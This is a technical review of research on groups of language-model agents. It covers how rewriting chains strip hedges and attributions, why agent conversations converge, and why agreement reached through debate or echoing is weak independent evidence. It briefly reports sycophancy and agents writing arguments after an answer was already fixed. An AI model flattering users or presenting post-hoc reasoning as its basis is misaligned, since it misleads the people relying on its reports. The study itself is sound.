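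Most of the change in scientific sentences came in the first rewrite, but changes to medical sentences kept accumulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Larger models in the same families were not reliably better at medical paraphrasing.

Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains instead toned down emphatic texts and firmed up hedged ones. Their ten sweetener texts ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain, and all ended near 4.4 on the 10-point scale. Both studies suggest that rewriting firms up tentative text, the kind that matters most for an agent's guess. If agent D had written that the 14:00 release *may* have broken the database connection, a few rewrites would probably have made the guess sound firmer.

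### Why the losses hide echoes

An attribution lets a reader match two posts to one source. If two agents write "according to the error monitor, 4% of orders are failing", a coordinator can see that both rely on the same reading. After a few rewrites, one post might say "checkout errors have reached 4%" and the other "one order in 25 is failing". Both keep the subject and the number but lose the source. Agent B's rewording and agent H's independent test also shared a subject and number, so a coordinator can't tell from these alone whether two posts come from one source.

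Losing hedges also makes copying harder to detect. An unusual caveat shared by two posts suggests that one came from the other. Once rewriting removes the caveat, both posts look like separate observations.

Even a cautious reader can go wrong. Suppose an independent check would report a rise in errors 90% of the time if errors had risen and 10% of the time if they hadn't. A report from such a check multiplies the odds of a real rise by 9. An echo, which would say the same thing either way, leaves them unchanged. If the attribution has gone and the coordinator thinks a post is equally likely to be a check or an echo, the right multiplier is

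(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 1.7

That allowance is sensible for one post, but if the coordinator applies it separately to five posts that are all echoes, the odds rise about fifteenfold with no new observations.

Drift makes the matching even harder. By the fiftieth translation, the lorry story had so little in common with the original that a duplicate detector might well treat it as separate news. Different content is therefore weak evidence of separate sources. Similar style is also weak evidence of a common source, since the sweetener texts began far apart in tone and ended up sounding alike.

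### How much depends on the instruction

Instructions can decide the result of an experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) raises this objection to research that uses language models to simulate human societies. It reviews 576 simulations, and the models that checked their prompts judged that about half contained instructions that steered the outcome.

The reviewers reran one experiment, a 15-agent telephone game, after removing the phrase "as accurately as possible" from the prompt that told agents to pass the message on. The messages then moved away from the original significantly faster. The reviewers conclude that the agents kept the message accurate in the first experiment because they were told to, and would not have done so by themselves.

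In a third version, the reviewers told agents to be as inaccurate as possible. The result did not differ significantly from the version with no instruction about accuracy (*p* = 0.079), but a result just short of significance doesn't show that uninstructed agents are as inaccurate as agents that are trying to get things wrong. The measure, cosine similarity, may also have missed some of the deliberate errors because it can stay high when a sentence says the opposite of the original.

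Adding a few words to the prompt to ask for accuracy slowed the loss. This is encouraging for anyone running a network of agents, but it makes the experiment unsuitable for simulating human rumours.

### What slows the loss

Mohamed and colleagues also found that more of the facts survived as prompts became stricter. They compared a bare request to translate, a standard prompt, and a detailed prompt that told the model not to add, omit or modify anything. This fits with Perez and colleagues' finding that open-ended tasks pull texts more strongly towards a default.

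Instructions are less effective at preserving hedges. Belem and colleagues added instructions to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original level of certainty. With all three instructions, the share of scientific paraphrases whose certainty changed fell from 51% to 40%. The last instruction roughly balanced increases and decreases in certainty, so the average bias nearly vanished even though many individual paraphrases still changed.

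Low temperature reduces some losses and worsens others. In Mohamed and colleagues' French chains, accuracy dipped slightly in the first two rounds at a temperature near zero and then held steady, whereas at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. Belem and colleagues, however, found that certainty changed 9% to 20% more often, mostly upwards, when models always chose the most probable next word. Perhaps the most probable wording of a claim is often the confident one. Operators who lower a network's temperature to protect facts should therefore check separately how hedges change.

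Access to the original record can matter more than the wording of the prompt. Liu (2026) tested this in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, using 56 small text games whose rules the players had to discover. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played one round each, each leaving a note of at most 300 characters for the next. These agents kept receiving new signals from the game, so the data processing inequality did not stop the chain from learning. All six models still learned less in the chain than alone, even though 300 characters were enough to state all the rules.

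Liu then changed one thing at a time. On the ten games where the model GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, it scored as follows out of 5:

| What the next player receives | What the note's writer can read | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 300-character note | previous note and own round | 1.65 |
| 300-character note | full record of all rounds | 3.47 |
| full record of all rounds | no note | 4.29 |
| own memory of all rounds | no note | 4.24 |

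The chain of notes lost 2.59 points compared with the single agent. Letting each writer see the full record recovered 1.82 points, or 70% of the loss, without making the note longer, so most of the loss came from summarising summaries. The recovered share was 82% for the stronger GPT-6 Astra but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, which was also worse at summarising a full record. Liu chose these games because the losses were large. Across all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.64 points and recovered 0.39.

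Agents usually preserved correct conclusions when they rewrote the notes, but they rarely filled in missing ones. For the same model, a correct fact was still correct in the next note 89% of the time, while a missing fact appeared only 14% of the time. An incorrect fact stayed incorrect in 60% of cases, and the next writer corrected it in 16%. Many rules became clear only from several rounds together, but writers tended to leave out observations they didn't yet understand, so the next agent couldn't combine them with its own.

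More elaborate instructions hardly helped. Asking for a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open gave a score of 1.57 on the ten hard games, slightly below the plain request. Allowing 1,500 characters instead of 300 raised the score from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because a longer note has room for raw observations as well as conclusions. Liu recommends storing the full record outside the agents' working context and writing every new summary from it or, where no record exists, using longer notes. In a feed, each post would need to carry some provenance so that an agent rewriting the sixth version could find the first.

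## Why do groups of agents run out of new content?

The agents in those chains had a text to pass on. Agents with no such task can write about anything, but in experiments they mostly return to a small set of themes. Researchers disagree about why, and some of the evidence for a "collapse" is weaker than the word implies.

### Three agents with nothing to do

Kong and colleagues, whose temperature experiment came up earlier, had three copies of one model talk to each other with no outside input. They told each agent that it existed in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules" and could take any action it wanted. In every round the agents spoke in random order, and a referee model passed their messages on to the others. The agents could see the recent conversation and retrieve older messages from memory. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, each produced three conversations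 of 1,000 rounds.

The agents kept using new words, and after 500 rounds the average conversation contained 3,572 different words. Drawing words at random, with the same frequencies as in the conversation, would have produced almost as many by then (3,382).

The meaning changed much less. Over the last 500 rounds, the mean cosine distance from the first ten rounds was 0.192 and had almost stopped growing.

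The researchers gave six questions from the forum AskReddit to groups of agents from four model families, then compared the first 20,000 tokens of human and AI replies to each question. The average distance from a discussion's opening stretch was 0.507 for humans and 0.367 for agents. In samples of 20 short passages, the Vendi Score was 11.2 for humans and 5.0 for agents. Each agent group had only three members, while each Reddit thread had many more contributors. Adjusting for this difference reduced the gap in the Vendi Score by about a quarter and the gap in distance by a tenth.

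### Staying close to the start is not the same as narrowing

A feed can stay close to its starting point and still be varied. Suppose the shop's agents begin with a mix of stock levels, refunds and slow searches, and still cover all three a month later. The distance from the start is then near zero, although the range of topics hasn't narrowed. If they end up discussing only the checkout, the distance is larger, and anyone who treats distance as a measure of diversity will wrongly conclude that the feed has become more varied.

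A plateau is also ambiguous, because a conversation in which every part drew on the same broad set of subjects would reach a steady distance almost immediately.

Kong and colleagues recognise this problem and add measures that do not depend on the starting point. One is the Vendi Score of ten random 16-token fragments, which fell from 7.16 in the first third of the conversations to 6.96 in the last third. The paper divides the score by the number of fragments, which makes the fall 0.020 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.038). This is a small change to call a collapse, but fragments of about a dozen words may be too short to show whether the range of subjects narrowed.

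A topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together and does not use embeddings, gives better evidence. The effective number of topics in a ten-round stretch fell from 2.38 in the first 100 rounds to 1.65 in the last 100, while the main topic's share rose from 71% to 84%. The result held in all 60 versions of the analysis, which varied the number of topics and the random starting point. The conversations narrowed, but they had covered little more than two topics at a time to begin with.

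The comparison with Reddit is also stronger evidence that agents' messages start out similar than that they become more similar over time. In a larger sample of 2,000 threads, the second comment was at a distance of 0.690 from the first, compared with 0.283 for the agents' messages. By the 92nd message, the distances were 0.748 and 0.458, so the gap had shrunk. Many Reddit users reply to the original question without reading the other comments, which probably explains part of the early gap. However, in the six matched discussions, the Vendi Score rose slightly over time for people and fell slightly for agents.

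### Thirteen attempts to keep the conversation varied

Kong and colleagues then tried thirteen kinds of change, mostly in 200-round conversations, with three runs for each model and condition. The table shows how much each change moved the average distance from the start, with a range where they tested several models or versions.

| What the researchers changed | Models tested | Change in distance from the start |
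|---|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 2 | 4 | −0.15 to +0.06 |
| Longer messages | 4 | −0.05 to +0.06 |
| Instructions and personas | 4 | −0.11 to +0.09 |
| No long-term memory | 1 | lower |
| More varied selection from memory | 4 | −0.07 to +0.03 |
| Penalty for repeating recent content | 1 | −0.03 |
| One, five or ten agents | 4 | −0.08 to +0.08 |
| Different agent software | 5 | −0.13 to +0.20 |
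| Three different models together | 1 mixture | −0.01 |
| Models with fewer safety refusals | 2 | −0.04 and +0.01 |
| Less sycophancy | 1 | +0.02 |
| Unrelated text every 30 rounds | 1 | +0.05 |
| Training that rewarded moving away | 1 | +0.40 |

Only the last of these increases was statistically reliable, and it came from agents writing gibberish. The researchers had trained Qwen 7B with rewards for text that differed from its recent messages, its opening and the other agents' messages. In one run, the resulting gibberish was largely variations on "next step" in English and Chinese. Each run produced different gibberish, so separate conversations also moved further apart. When the researchers measured from the second ten rounds of each conversation instead of the first ten, the increase shrank to 0.09 and was no longer reliable.

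Nonsensical text also makes the temperature result harder to interpret. At a temperature of 2, the transcripts contain broken sentences, stray code and fragments of several languages, and an embedding model may treat all such text as similar. Phi-4's fall in semantic diversity therefore shows that random words don't add ideas, but it doesn't show that the agents converged on one idea. Conversations generally moved furthest from their start at moderate temperatures.

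The other results do not rule out an effect. GPT-4-mini's unmodified conversations ended an average distance of about 0.11 from their start. With three runs per condition, the standard error of a comparison was about 0.04, so a change would have had to increase that distance by roughly 70% to be distinguishable from chance. Moving Phi-4 to AutoGen, a toolkit for building groups of agents, more than doubled its distance, from about 0.17 to 0.37, but even this increase missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.06).

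Prompts had mixed effects. Telling the agents to treat everything in their memory as a list of forbidden topics raised the distance in all four models, by 0.02 to 0.09, but separate conversations did not become more different from one another. Another prompt set up a brainstorming session with an explorer, a critic and an agent responsible for keeping neglected ideas in the discussion. The distance fell in all four models, and reliably in two. But these agents had AI research as their subject from the first round, so they may have had less reason to move away from it.

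### One agent alone, and a possible mechanism

The most informative change was leaving a single agent with only its own earlier messages. Its messages moved away from its opening and then changed more slowly, much as the groups' did, so the plateau doesn't require several agents. The lone agent also used fewer different words, so a group's larger vocabulary can make its conversation look livelier than it is.

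Kong and colleagues found evidence that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to, is not the main reason groups of agents run out of new content. They identified a direction in Llama 3 8B's internal activity that distinguished answers agreeing with a person's views from answers that did not, then shifted the activity away from agreement while the model wrote. The model's preference for agreeable answers fell by 58%, but its conversations stayed about as close to their start as before. The change also made its answers needlessly contrary. Asked whether it agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, the model began with "No" and then called the statement a mathematical fact. The evidence comes from only three runs of one small model.

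The researchers suggest that the agents are in a feedback loop, where whatever is common in the conversation so far becomes more likely to appear again. Some of a language model's attention heads could produce this loop. An attention head determines which earlier tokens the model draws on when it predicts the next one. Those called induction heads help the model copy patterns. When a token recurs, they attend to what followed it before and make the same continuation more likely.

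Kong and colleagues replayed conversations through Llama 3 8B and examined 759 such recurrences. The model's top prediction was the most common earlier continuation 61% of the time. On average, that continuation scored 3.92 higher than the less common ones, making it about 50 times as likely. In rounds where the induction heads attended more strongly to the common continuation, the model tended to predict it more strongly. This attention grew slightly over the conversation.

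Each repetition would then give the model another example to copy. But the researchers did not switch off the induction heads to see whether the conversations became more varied. These heads are active in any repetitive text, so their activity could be a result of the repetition rather than its cause.

The evidence from rare words has a similar weakness. By round 200, 92% of the words that were common early on were still in use, compared with 17% of the rare ones. Rare words have fewer chances to recur, so some gap would appear even if the agents' habits never changed.

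### Two-model loops and a shared memory

Some closed loops end in literal repetition. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact in a Multi-Agentic Setup* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025), two older models, Mistral Nemo 12B and Llama 2 13B, took turns continuing each other's text. Each model saw only the other's last output, at most 50 tokens long. The 50 conversations started with sentences from novels, news articles, scientific papers, Wikipedia and a chatbot.

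In 35 of the 50 conversations, the models began repeating the same or similar text within 25 turns. One conversation began with train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and became a list of places the narrator liked to visit: the local grocery store, the local pharmacy, the local post office. The other 15 did not become repetitive, though some jumped abruptly to code or lists of numbers.

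Both were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or be agreeable, so a loop can form without that further training. But older base models often repeat themselves even when they run alone, and with only 50 tokens of context, these two had little else to draw on. Current agents, with long memories and instructions, may behave quite differently.

In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated something closer to a shared feed. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, shared a store that began with 20 posts about cryptocurrencies. At each step, every model read a random half of the store and wrote a one-sentence forecast for Bitcoin. The researchers had each model answer 40 times to measure how much its answers varied, and added one answer from each model to the store.

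At first the forecasts differed. Llama's mentioned a price of about $30,000 and an interest-rate decision, DeepSeek's named PayPal, JPMorgan and Tesla, and Mistral's brought up stablecoins and central-bank digital currencies. After 60 steps, all three predicted growing mainstream adoption, along with regulatory decisions, volatility and security concerns, in almost the same words. A combined measure of the distance between the models' average answers fell from over 20 to about 5. Each model's 40 answers had also become nearly identical to one another.

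By then the store held about 200 texts, 90% of them from the models. But a random half of the store still contained ten of the original posts on average, as it had at the start. The specific facts were still available to the models, mixed in with about 90 generic forecasts.

The number of texts read per answer also rose, from 10 to about 100. A one-sentence summary of 100 posts will probably be more general than a one-sentence summary of 10, even if people wrote all the posts. A second run with 200 human posts would have separated this effect from the effect of reading other models' answers.

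### Ten thousand research proposals

Chen and colleagues measured how much the final products of separate groups differ, rather than following a conversation over time as the experiments above do. In their standard setting, three agents running on DeepSeek-V3 discussed a machine learning topic and then wrote one research proposal. They ran 50 sessions on each of 20 topics, which gave 1,000 proposals per setting and more than 10,000 in all. The groups did not read one another's proposals.

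The main comparison varied the agents' roles. Each Vendi Score covers all the proposals from one kind of group, and the other columns are average marks out of 10.

| Kind of group | Vendi Score | Overall quality | Novelty | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researchers without a leader | 8.08 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| Senior leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| Mixed seniority | 6.08 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
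| No assigned roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

The junior groups' titles were more varied than the expert groups'. On neuroscience, the expert groups kept returning to multi-scale models of synaptic plasticity with clinical uses. The junior groups proposed work on attention, memory replay during rest, and alternatives to the standard method of training neural networks. Across all topics, the junior groups used 958 different words in 632 titles, while the expert groups used 729 in 924 titles.

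The junior groups' proposals were more varied as a set and more workable, but individually they scored lowest for novelty. Expert groups might therefore be the better choice for one impressive proposal, and junior groups for many different starting points. DeepSeek-V3 itself assigned the quality scores, and it rated only 60 proposals from each kind of group. People checked the diversity scores but not the quality scores.

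The groups with a leader have the second-highest Vendi Score in the table, although Chen and colleagues describe them as collapsing into agreement. The transcripts do show deference. Collaborators opened with phrases such as "Building on" in about 61% of the leader-led sessions, and opened by pushing back in fewer than 1%. But deference within a group does not necessarily make groups similar to one another, since each leader may set a different direction.

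In the paper, increasing the group size from three agents to seven raised the total Vendi Score from 3.09 to 3.32, so four extra agents made the set of proposals only about 7% more varied. The score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, but this does not show a loss of diversity. Each group wrote one proposal whatever its size, and the researchers compared 50 proposals per topic every time, so the score per agent would have fallen to 0.44 even if the total had not changed.

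Within a session, the group's average position in embedding space shifted less with each round, while individual contributions moved further apart around it. The agents settled on a direction and then explored a wider range of ideas around it. These sessions were much shorter than Kong and colleagues' conversations, and they had a subject.

### Three explanations

Kong and colleagues attribute the narrowing to models generating text from their own earlier output. Their best evidence is the single-agent control, which removes social pressure but still has the agent reread its own output. The loops between base models are also consistent with this explanation. But it cannot account for similarity between separate sessions, which share no text, such as the interest in synaptic plasticity across the 50 groups that discussed neuroscience.

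Shared training can explain that similarity, since copies of one model start with the same habits. It also fits another result from Kong and colleagues, in which a classifier could still identify which model had written the late rounds. The classifier gave the correct model an average probability of 0.72 to 0.99, compared with 0.20 for guessing. Each model had settled into its own range of output, which resembles the model-specific defaults in rewriting chains.

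The two main studies disagree on whether mixing models helps, as it should if shared training is the problem. Chen and colleagues combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 in junior groups. The average Vendi Score within a topic rose from 2.75 to 3.40, with gains in 19 of 20 topics. Kong and colleagues' mixture of three models moved no further from its starting point than the single-model groups did, and its separate conversations became more alike. Chen and colleagues measured proposals written after a short discussion, while Kong and colleagues measured 200 rounds of aimless talk. Perhaps different models bring different ideas to a task but still settle into a routine when they have no task.

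Chen and colleagues also report that mixing models raised the score of expert groups by 34%, from 2.20 to 2.94. But what appears to be the same single-model condition scores 3.09 elsewhere in the paper. Against that baseline, mixing would have slightly reduced variety, so this gain is doubtful.

The researchers attribute the gap between 8.08 and 4.65 to the structure of the interaction, meaning who leads and who sees what and when. Both scores came from the same model, which shows that the set-up matters a great deal. But the roles changed along with the structure, and an agent playing a curious first-year student might propose different things from an expert even when working alone. When the researchers put senior and junior agents in the same leaderless discussion, the senior ones were slightly more varied, at 3.02 against 2.89, so seniority alone doesn't reduce variety.

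Chen and colleagues recommend that agents write a first round in private, which should help if early contact is what narrows their ideas. The private round did make ideas within a session more varied at the start, but the results for the final proposals support the recommendation less clearly. When agents played senior researchers, the score within a topic was 2.67 with a private start and 3.13 when everyone could read everything from the beginning. The private start did worse on all 20 topics. With student agents there was almost no difference.

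GPT-5.1 gave the same ranking, with 2.53 for the private start and 2.82 for full visibility, but an ordinary discussion scored only 1.66. The arrangement clearly affects the result, but less contact does not always mean more variety.

All three explanations can be partly right. Training may set the range of ideas a model tends to produce, rereading may keep a conversation within part of that range, and roles and turn-taking may affect which part.

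### What outside input changes

The most direct test of outside input is in Kong and colleagues' table. The researchers added unrelated passages to the agents' prompts every 30 rounds, and the conversations moved away and then returned. The test used only GPT-4-mini, in three runs. The passages never entered the agents' long-term memory, and the agents had no reason to follow them up. Agent E's log reading differed because it bore on a question the other agents were already discussing and it stayed in the feed.

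*LLM Web Dynamics* suggests that storing outside material is not enough either. Its 20 original posts stayed available throughout the simulation, but the models' answers made up a growing share of the available text. A steady supply of new posts might have kept the forecasts more specific, but the simulation added none.

Chen and colleagues' agents could search the scientific literature, so they were not in a closed loop, but the expert groups evidently still produced similar proposals. The researchers did not compare groups with and without the search tool, so its effect is unknown. Agents on the same model may also search for the same things and find the same papers.

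Liu's text games are closer to agent E's situation, because every round gave the players new evidence about the rules, and the chain of agents did learn from it. But Liu scored how many rules the players got right, not how varied their notes were, so a group could do well while writing the same few sentences in every round.

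## Is agreement among agents independent evidence?

Agents that keep writing the same few sentences will usually agree with one another. As with the checkout posts, how much weight that agreement deserves as evidence depends on whether the agents checked for themselves or read the same message.

### Counting one report three times

Suppose a coordinator starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a software release broke the checkout. It then receives a report that is four times as likely if the release is to blame as if it is not. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so the coordinator's estimate rises to 50%.

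Now suppose the coordinator sees the report only through three agents, each of which has reworded it. If it treats the three echoes as independent reports, it multiplies the odds by 4 three times:

(0.2 / 0.8) × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16

Odds of 16:1 correspond to a belief of 94%, but the echoes all repeat one report, so the right figure is still 50%. Counting them as separate reports is called double counting. People make this mistake too, and *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites research on it under the names "correlation neglect" and "illusion of consensus".

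Two reports can also be partly independent. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) borrows Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Two different newspapers that relied on one wire-service report would give him slightly more evidence, perhaps because either editor could have rejected a story that looked wrong. Many remixes are like these newspapers. An agent could have left out a claim it found implausible, so its decision to repeat the claim is weak evidence for it.

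The models tested in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) heavily discounted exact repetitions, but agents that rephrase a signal rarely repeat it exactly. The models were also more likely to accept a wrong answer from an outside source if they already found it plausible. Copies of one model will tend to find the same wrong answers plausible, so if one copy accepts an error, the others may easily accept it too.

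### How many voters is a group worth?

The effective number of independent voters puts a figure on this dependence. Let *p* be the probability that an agent answers a question correctly. If *n* agents answer independently, the share of them that are right has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If the correlation between any two agents' correctness is ρ, the variance becomes

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

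The effective number is the size of the independent group that would have the same variance:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives the formula this way. It is exact when every pair of agents is equally correlated and approximate otherwise. For three agents, it gives 3/1.5, or 2.0 voters, when ρ = 0.25, and 3/2.8, or 1.07, when ρ = 0.9. Extra agents soon stop helping because the number cannot exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.25, a thousand agents count as slightly fewer than four independent ones.

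Agents' answers can be highly correlated even if the agents never read each other's messages. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave the same classification tasks to nine models from seven families and found that the panel was worth about two independent voters. By the formula, that implies an average correlation of about 0.44. Similar training data and questions that are hard for every model could each explain some of this correlation.

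The effective number measures how much additional agents' opinions add to the first agent's, not how accurate the agents are. Three agents that are always right or wrong together count as one voter, whether they are right 95% of the time or 55%.

### Debate compared with reflection

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured how much of this dependence comes from agents reading each other's answers. They assembled 2,400 questions in three equal groups, covering knowledge and reasoning, values and moral judgement, and requests that a model might have to refuse. Of these, 1,700 have a reference answer.

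The experiments used three small open models, and each group consisted of three copies of the same model. Each agent first answered alone. In the debate condition, the agents then revised their answers over three rounds, reading the others' latest responses each time. In the reflection control, they received the same messages with the other agents' responses removed. Agents had the same number of chances to revise in both conditions, so any difference in results comes from reading the other agents' responses.

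The table compares debate with reflection and with a majority vote on the agents' first answers. Wrong unanimity is the share of questions on which all three agents give the same wrong answer. A question is contested if the agents' first answers were not unanimous.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, debate minus first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
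| Wrong unanimity, debate minus reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Effective voters, all labelled questions: debate | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Effective voters, all labelled questions: reflection | 1.31 | 1.62 | 1.27 |
| Effective voters, contested questions: debate | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| Effective voters, contested questions: reflection | 2.34 | 1.80 | 2.25 |

Debate therefore raised accuracy by about one point at most, and Llama's half-point gain could be chance. These comparisons exclude questions where the software could not read every agent's answer. Including them would have raised the gain to about three points, but only because unreadable first answers counted against the vote.

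Llama's average also combines opposite results. Debate raised its accuracy on safety questions from 73.9% to 78.1%, but accuracy on knowledge questions fell from 75.7% to 71.6%. On the knowledge questions, wrong unanimity was 22.9% after debate and 11.0% after reflection.

The researchers continued the debates for twelve rounds on 600 of the questions. On contested questions, three debaters were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that had only reflected. By then, 94% to 99% of the debating groups that started out divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the reflecting groups.

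The figures for debaters follow almost automatically from their unanimity. Agents that always give the same answer are always right or wrong together, so their effective number is 1 even if the debate has led them to the truth. The contested questions also make reflecting agents look more independent than they were overall, since the researchers selected those questions because the agents had disagreed. Across all the labelled questions, reflecting agents counted as only 1.27 to 1.62 voters, so three copies of one model had little independence for debate to remove.

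Unanimous wrong answers are better evidence of harm, but they become more common partly because agents agree more often overall. After twelve rounds on all 600 questions, Qwen's debaters agreed 99.3% of the time and agreed on a wrong answer 13.7% of the time. The figures for reflection were 83.6% and 8.8%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the share of unanimous answers that were wrong, about 14% after debate and 11% after reflection. These shares are rough because only answers to labelled questions can be counted as wrong.

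A unanimous answer was therefore only slightly less reliable after debate. Debate did more harm by removing disagreement that a coordinator could have used to decide which answers to check. Fewer than 1% of the groups were divided after debate, compared with about 16% after reflection.

All three models had 8 to 10 billion parameters, and larger models might be better at recognising a peer's mistake. Claude Opus 5 wrote 610 of the questions, and the paper reports no independent human check of their reference answers.

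### How the agreement forms

Debate mostly spread the initial majority's answer. When a group began with a 2–1 split and became unanimous, it settled on that answer 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. When the initial majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama debaters each became unanimous on its wrong answer in 76% of cases. Without communication, this happened in 54% of cases for Qwen and 43% for Llama.

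An agent that changes its answer normally writes an argument for the new one, which can look like fresh reasoning. Batra and colleagues tested whether the argument came before the decision to change. They took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, removed the reasoning, and made the agent answer immediately after reading the round's messages. For Qwen, this immediate answer matched the eventual one in 65% of the changes in debate, compared with 22% in reflection. The gap was similar for Gemma (49% against 13%) and smaller for Llama (52% against 35%).

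In many cases, then, the agent's new answer was fixed before it wrote any argument for it. A coordinator that counts the argument as separate support may be counting the same signal twice, even though the stated reasons are new.

The agents responded to their peers' reasoning as well as their final answers. Qwen's preference moved more when it saw only a peer's reasoning than when it saw only the peer's answer, and the reasoning accounted for about 69% of the combined effect. Descriptions of the peer also mattered, and telling an agent that a peer had a strong record on similar questions had more influence than calling the peer a professor. Giving more weight to a strong record is sensible if the record is real, but an agent that reads the description in a message cannot check it.

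In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different developers debate 1,754 questions. The agents finished with a 2–1 split on 686 of them, and the lone agent was right in 25.5% of those splits. The researchers attribute this to correlated errors, but independent agents could produce the same figure. If three independent agents each answered yes-or-no questions correctly 75% of the time, the lone agent would be right in 25% of their 2–1 splits.

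Knowing which majorities to overturn is harder. When He and colleagues asked another language model to judge the debates, it did more harm than good. A small statistical classifier did better, and 81.2% of its reversals were correct. It used features of the transcript such as who had changed position and whether the minority had introduced new arguments. The researchers chose its cut-off separately for each benchmark using predictions on that benchmark, so it would probably do worse on unfamiliar questions.

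### Why talking need not improve accuracy

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect little from debate. In its model, an agent has a weight for each possible answer. If the right answer has weight *a* and the weights sum to *A*, the agent gives the right answer with probability *p* = *a*/*A*.

After each round, the agent reads *m* answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the weight of an answer every time it appears. If *c* of the answers are right, its new probability is

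*p*′ = (*a* + *c*) / (*A* + *m*)

The expected value of *c* is the sum of the *m* agents' probabilities of being right. The theorem assumes symmetry, meaning that the average of these probabilities equals the agent's own *p*. The expected value of *c* is then *mp*. Since *a* = *pA*,

E[*p*′] = (*pA* + *mp*) / (*A* + *m*) = *p*

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. A particular debate can raise or lower the agent's accuracy, but its average accuracy stays the same.

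For example, suppose three agents each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. After one round, that probability becomes 6/13, 7/13, 8/13 or 9/13, depending on whether none, one, two or all three of them were right. These values range from 46% to 69%, but weighted by how likely each is, they still average exactly 60%.

Symmetry holds if the agents start with the same beliefs and all read every answer. It can fail if, for instance, three agents form a line and only the middle one reads both of the others, because their beliefs then diverge.

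The model assumes that each agent double counts evidence by treating its peers' answers as new observations, even though no agent has observed anything new. An agent's total weight rises from 10 to 13 after one round and to 40 after ten, so its beliefs become harder to change but no more accurate on average.

The theorem concerns the accuracy of a single agent, so a majority vote can still become less accurate when agents copy one another. Three independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 64.8% of the time. If they copy one another until they all agree, with no preference for right answers, the majority is right only 60% of the time. *PACE* proves a general version, in which imitation reduces the accuracy of a vote to that of a single answer.

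Choi and colleagues also compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, using five agents. For Qwen2.5 7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best debate design 73.8%, and a majority vote without debate 76.9%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%, in the same order. Voting therefore accounts for most of the benefit of having several agents.

For Qwen, the gap between voting and debate comes entirely from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both averaged about 73%. For Llama, voting still led debate by about two points when arithmetic was excluded.

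The researchers describe the agents' average accuracy as essentially flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts, but Qwen's accuracy in formal logic fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds. The theorem's model treats a debate as a count of answers, whereas real agents also read arguments, which can move them systematically towards the right answer or away from it.

### What can tip a debate towards the truth

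*PACE* includes a simple way to see which direction a debate will take. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability *u*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *v*. Average accuracy then changes by

(1 − *p*)*u* − *pv*

and moves towards *u*/(*u* + *v*). If *u* is 0.3 and *v* is 0.1, that level is 75%. Agents that start at 60% improve to 66% after one round, while agents that start at 90% fall to 84%. Even if agents correct errors three times as readily as they abandon right answers, debate can therefore hurt on easy questions. Real values of *u* and *v* would depend on how many peers are right, which this calculation ignores.

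Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, found that debate tended to help more on harder sets of questions. They also proved that the martingale property can no longer hold when each agent states how sure it is and its peers give more weight to confident answers. If confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, the expected belief in the right answer rises.

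For instance, suppose agents are right 60% of the time and report an average confidence of 8 out of 10 when right and 5 when wrong. Right answers then receive 4.8 of every 6.8 units of added weight, or about 71%, which pulls beliefs up from 60%. If agents were just as confident when wrong, right answers would receive only 60% of the added weight.

Language models are often overconfident, so the researchers trained theirs to report confidence more accurately and to use the confidence of other agents. They also started debates with more varied answers by drawing ten and selecting the five with the most distinct conclusions. For Qwen2.5 7B, this raised from 79% to 91% the chance that at least one of the five was right.

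With both changes, debate beat majority voting by 0.2 to 7.1 points in all 16 comparisons, which covered two models and eight sets of questions, some of them overlapping. Training accounts for some of the gain, because the voting baseline appears to use the original models. But Zhu and colleagues also trained a version to pick the best answer without rewarding accurate confidence. With the same varied start, the version with confidence did better in 15 of 16 comparisons, though sometimes by a fraction of a point. This is good evidence that the confidence scores themselves helped.

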